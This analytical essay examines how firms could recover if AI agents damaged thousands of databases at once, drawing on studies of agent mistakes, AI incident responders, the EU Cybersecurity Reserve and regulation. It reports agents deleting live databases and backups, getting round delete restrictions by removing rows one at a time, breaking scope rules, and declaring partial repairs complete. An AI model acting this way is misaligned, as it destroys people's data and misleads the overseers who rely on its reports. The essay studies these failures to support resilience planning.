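In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) scripted 22 typical mistakes and ran them, with no AI involved, on four widely used databases. Without backups, the four nearly always lost the same data. The one exception was a command that deleted the orders table inside a transaction, a group of changes that a user can cancel together. When the script canceled the transaction, PostgreSQL and SQLite brought the table back, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion final.

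The differences were larger when the researchers had small AI models work on nine types of database, in tasks that contained hazards. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table, and none of 432 trials in its default setup permanently lost protected data. On MySQL and SQLite, about 15% of trials did. ClickHouse can restore a deleted table, but by default only for eight minutes. To recover from the same mistake, a firm using Cassandra might need one command and a firm using MySQL might need a backup, while a firm using ClickHouse would depend on how quickly its staff noticed.

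Specialists could write one fix for each type of database, so a handful of fixes could serve thousands of firms. These fixes can't supply each firm's missing records, but the steps for restoring those records may be the same at every firm. A host that holds a recent copy of every customer's database can automate those steps.

In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a copy that only they could reach. If a thousand customers had needed the same help at once, Amazon could presumably have written a script to restore their data. Kaya and colleagues note that the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach, as it did at Replit and PocketOS.

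Responders also need to know what each agent did. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20% of the damaging trials, the agent left no usable account of the damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before it could report. A log of the agent's commands would provide the missing information, and larger models may report better. But a firm without a log would need someone to compare its data with an earlier copy.

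A shared fix could plausibly reach 84% of firms if the agents all ran one destructive command and most of the firms used the same few large hosts. It would reach far fewer if the agents had spent four months merging customer records, each in its own way.

### AI agents as responders

AI agents could also do some of the specialists' work. A response firm that can't train a thousand new people in a week can still run a thousand more copies of a model. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that an attempted repair by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28 on average. At that price, one attempt at each of the 5,000 firms would cost about $16,000.

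The researchers broke live copies of three business applications in 20 ways and gave each agent an hour to repair them. An agent passed only if the application worked under continued traffic, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted scope. In 3,000 trials, the best setup passed 64.3% of the time.

The agents found a correct first step quickly, in a median of 3.3 minutes. They were worse at detecting when the repair was complete. In 55% of the trials they carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent stopped before the application had recovered. In nearly all the other failures it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting it had already repaired. On tasks with several faults, agents that had made only part of the repair declared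 it complete in 549 of 595 trials.

A firm therefore can't rely on an agent's report that its systems are working again. Suppose agents restore 60% of the 5,000 firms, and a specialist spends 20 hours checking the result at each of the 5,000. If the other 2,000 firms still need 400 hours each, the teams finish after 4.5 weeks.

Databases may be harder to repair than these applications. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 test of repairs to live PostgreSQL databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. At 17.9%, the teams would need 8.7 weeks. The newest models would probably do better, but it is hard to know by how much.

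Some firms will also need to rule out an attacker. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) staged complete attacks on ten servers and gave the disks to 23 models, which wrote reports on what had happened and plans for cleaning up. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and planned a repair for everything on any server. The models usually found what the security alerts pointed to but missed less obvious changes. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but even one back door left open could let the attacker return.

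Agents did much worse in a test with many simultaneous faults. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents looked after a live application while about sixty faults arrived in an hour, with around six active at a time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and a program that followed fixed rules without any AI came second. The test removed each fault four to twelve minutes after it began, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before then.

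This result is more relevant to a hosting company, where one agent might face the failures of many customers at once, than to 5,000 separate firms. The agents struggled with overlapping faults in one system, whereas each firm could have its own agent, and a firm with a deleted database has days rather than minutes to recover it. The test also did not use the strongest models available.

### Results from companies that already use them

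Large companies already use AI in real outages. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that investigates failures and advises the engineers, who make the repairs. The system identified the exact cause in 45% of the cases the researchers could score, and pointed in a useful direction in 60%.

Meta's engineers ended outages about 52% sooner with help from Diviner, an AI responder, in groups whose experts had written it guides to their own systems. In groups without such guides, they ended outages only 0–10% sooner. The comparison is observational, so the outages where staff used Diviner may have differed from those where they didn't. The result still suggests that an AI responder would help least at firms where it had not been used before, and outside specialists would often be using it at such firms.

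Diviner also shows why faster repairs may not shorten the queue by as much. The effort engineers spent bringing an outage under control fell by about 15%, much less than the time did. The queue depends on hours of effort, so if the 400 hours per firm fell by 15%, the last firm would still wait 8.5 weeks.

The most impressive results come from familiar failures. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes a cloud network with over 12 million devices, where AI agents resolved 96.6% of qualified incidents without human help. An incident qualified if it fell into a category the company had cleared for the agents, and the number of these categories grew from 12 to 47 in six months. The average time to resolve common incidents fell from 10.2 hours to five minutes. A new kind of AI failure would not be in a cleared category on the first day, but it could be by the second week, after people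 had repaired enough cases to teach the agents how.

### When the failed model is also the repair tool

If responders use the same model that has just damaged thousands of databases, they may lose access to it during the recovery, because the provider withdraws it or clients refuse to allow it on their systems. If they keep using it, they may repeat its mistake.

Suppose this reduces the output of all 500 teams by 30%. They then supply 140,000 hours a week instead of 200,000, and the last firm is back after 14.3 weeks instead of ten. If firms can hold out for four weeks, the teams save 1,400 of them instead of 2,000. If only half the teams used the failed model, the last firm would be back after 11.8 weeks. The 30% is an assumption, and the actual loss will probably rise as responders give more of their work to AI.

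The loss is worse for a plan that relies on AI to expand capacity. The wait is 4.5 weeks when agents restore 60% of the firms, but it returns to 14.3 weeks if clients then ban all AI agents and the specialists also lose 30% of their own output.

Clients might well be reluctant to let AI agents help with recovery. Malik found that distrust was the hardest obstacle to letting agents act alone, and that companies treat human errors as lessons but AI errors as failures of the system. A company that has just lost its database to an agent will not easily trust another one.

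A second provider's model solves most of the problem if the first is merely unavailable. Averaged over the settings in Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 passed 26%. A team that switched between the first two would therefore lose little, but one whose backup was Grok 4.7 would lose much more. Switching is easier if the team has prepared for it. Ghosh and colleagues designed Diviner so that Meta can change the underlying model without rewriting the investigation plans.

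But thousands of other customers may switch to the same provider that day, and it may not have enough computers to serve them all. If the backup model restores only two-thirds of the output the teams lost, they work at 90% of normal and finish after 11.1 weeks.

The second model is less reliable as protection against the original mistake, because different models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Having one model check another's repairs has a further weakness, because models acting as judges tend to favor models that resemble them, as Ghanem notes.

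The risk that a second model will repeat a failure depends on the failure's cause. If the cause was a bad update to one model, another provider's model probably doesn't have the same fault. If agents misread a vague software manual, the second model may misread it too, and could damage the firm's last good copy. A team can reduce this danger by letting the agent work only on a duplicate of that copy.

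### The EU's reserve of responders

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/38 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set up the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, in which private security companies commit to help with large incidents when a government asks. ENISA, the EU agency that runs the Reserve, gives its budget as €36 million for 2025–2027 on its page *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. The Reserve has 47 providers and has also covered Ukraine since June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Organizations in Case of Cyber-Attacks*.

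If an expert costs €1,500 a day, the EU's whole three-year budget would buy 24,000 expert-days, or 192,000 hours. That is a little less than the 500 teams supply in one week, and under 10% of the 2 million hours the 5,000 firms need. It would restore 480 firms if the EU spent it all on one event, or 160 if the EU spent only one year's share. At €1,000 a day, the budget would still cover only 14% of the work.

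More money would help only up to a point. Buying all 250,000 expert-days would cost €375 million, which governments could find in an emergency. But the Reserve hires people who already work for response firms, so in the example they are probably among the 5,000 specialists. Using the Reserve would mostly change which victims those specialists help first.

That can still be valuable, because the regulation ranks competing requests by criteria that include the severity of the incident, the importance of the organization and the risk that the damage will spread to other countries. Helping a hospital before a furniture wholesaler makes more sense than helping whoever has a retainer or called first, though the wholesaler probably couldn't use the Reserve at all, because it serves only public bodies and organizations in critical sectors. The regulation requires a reply within 48 hours, but a team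 may take longer to start work.

The Reserve also deals sensibly with the cost of keeping responders idle. If nobody needs the days that the EU has paid for, providers can use them for exercises, training and other preparation. The steady income could lead providers to hire more people, and responders can drop this work in an emergency, unlike an investigation for another client.

### Mutual aid

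Electric utilities expand their repair capacity by lending each other crews. When a hurricane brings down power lines in one region, crews drive in from regions the storm missed, and the utility they help pays for them. This lets each utility employ only enough people for ordinary weather and still repair the damage from a rare storm.

Suppose 50 utilities have 100 crews each, and a storm causes 3,000 crew-days of damage at each of the *k* utilities it hits. If the others lend half their crews and divide them equally, each damaged utility has

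100 + 50(50 − *k*)/*k* crews.

| Utilities hit | Crews at each damaged utility | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,550 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 300 | 10 |
| 25 | 150 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 30 |

When all 50 utilities are hit, none has a crew to lend, and each recovers as slowly as it would alone. Most of the benefit of sharing crews is already lost when half are hit.

Mutual aid between utilities works because storms rarely hit every utility in a country at once. A fault in an AI model can affect every firm that uses the model, wherever it is located. Firms could still make mutual aid work by choosing partners that use other models and telling each other when they switch. The EU's regulation funds technical help from one member state to another, but a failure that hit the same industries in every state would leave few experts free to travel.

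### Reducing the work before a failure

Preparation shortens the queue, as a shared fix does. If half the 5,000 firms can restore themselves with 20 hours of specialist help each, and a shared fix reaches 60% of the others, only 1,000 firms need the full 400 hours. The last firm is back after 2.4 weeks.

Separate backups are the most obvious preparation, and the evidence for them is good. In Kaya and colleagues' scripted tests, between 15 and 18 of the mistakes caused permanent loss on each of the four databases, but none did with the minimum backup the vendors recommend. The researchers took the backups just before the mistakes, so no new work was at risk, whereas a real firm would lose whatever it had entered since its last backup. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the backup did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

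A backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. The researchers had put a copy of the orders table next to the original, and in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agents destroyed only that copy. In most of those trials, the researchers had asked the agent to remove everything not on a list that omitted the backup. In the others, the agent was trying to free disk space and found the backup the easiest thing to delete.

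Limiting agents' permissions did not reduce permanent data loss on PostgreSQL, where 21 of 432 trials lost original data with full rights and 21 of 432 did with restricted rights. Agents often need permission to delete rows to do useful work, and some that could not empty a table with one command did it row by row with another. On two other data systems, Valkey and Kafka, restricted rights prevented all permanent losses of original data, mainly by blocking the commands that had caused most of them. The models tested were small, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial agents, but a better model with permission to delete rows could do the same damage.

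Rehearsals help find backups that don't work. But a backup provider would have to rehearse with many customers at once to learn how long a restore would take in a mass failure. Even a hundred customers restoring on the same Sunday could reveal a timeout or bandwidth shortage that separate rehearsals would miss.

Releasing a model update in stages can prevent the queue altogether if the fault appears early. If a provider sends the update to a tenth of the 5,000 firms and stops when they fail, only 500 firms need help, and each gets one of the 500 teams on the first day.

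Much of the benefit of preparation goes to other firms. If the wholesaler cuts its need for help from 400 hours to 20, every firm behind it in the queue gets help about five working minutes sooner. If 2,500 firms are behind it, they save a total of 190 working hours of waiting, or nearly five working weeks, but the wholesaler gains nothing from this. A firm that weighs only its own costs, as NIST advises, will therefore spend less on preparation than would be best for all the firms together, which is a reason for regulators to set a minimum.

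### What regulators require

Financial regulators have gone further than most. According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, British banks and other financial firms must identify their important services and decide how much disruption each can tolerate. They must show that they can stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. An AI system that supports such a service falls under these rules like any other technology. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, has similar requirements for testing and for managing outside suppliers.

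The British Treasury can also designate a shared supplier as critical if its failure would threaten the financial system, which allows regulators to supervise it directly. Commentators expect large AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. In a joint statement on the most advanced AI models in May 2026, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority urged firms to strengthen their oversight of suppliers and their ability to recover, but added no new rules.

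*The AI Resilience Gap* also recommends that firms actually run their fallbacks. A bank's plan to return to manual work will not work if its staff have lost the skills.

None of the requirements in that account would test whether many firms could recover together. The paper treats the link between one firm's ability to replace a supplier and the whole sector's exposure as an open problem. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve regulation supports coordinated testing across critical sectors, using common scenarios. But participation is voluntary, and its examples are looking for security weaknesses and assessing threats, not restoring data. Regulators may still run joint recovery exercises, since they don't need a specific rule to do so.

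Organizations can all pass their individual recovery tests even though their plans would fail if used at the same time. Suppose 100 banks each name the same response firm, which can handle 40 cases at a time. Each bank rehearses with the firm on a different day and passes. If all 100 fail together, 60 will have no responder at first. A regulator could discover this without simulating a mass failure. It could collect the names of the responders and backup providers in every bank's plan and ask each supplier how many of those banks it could serve at once.
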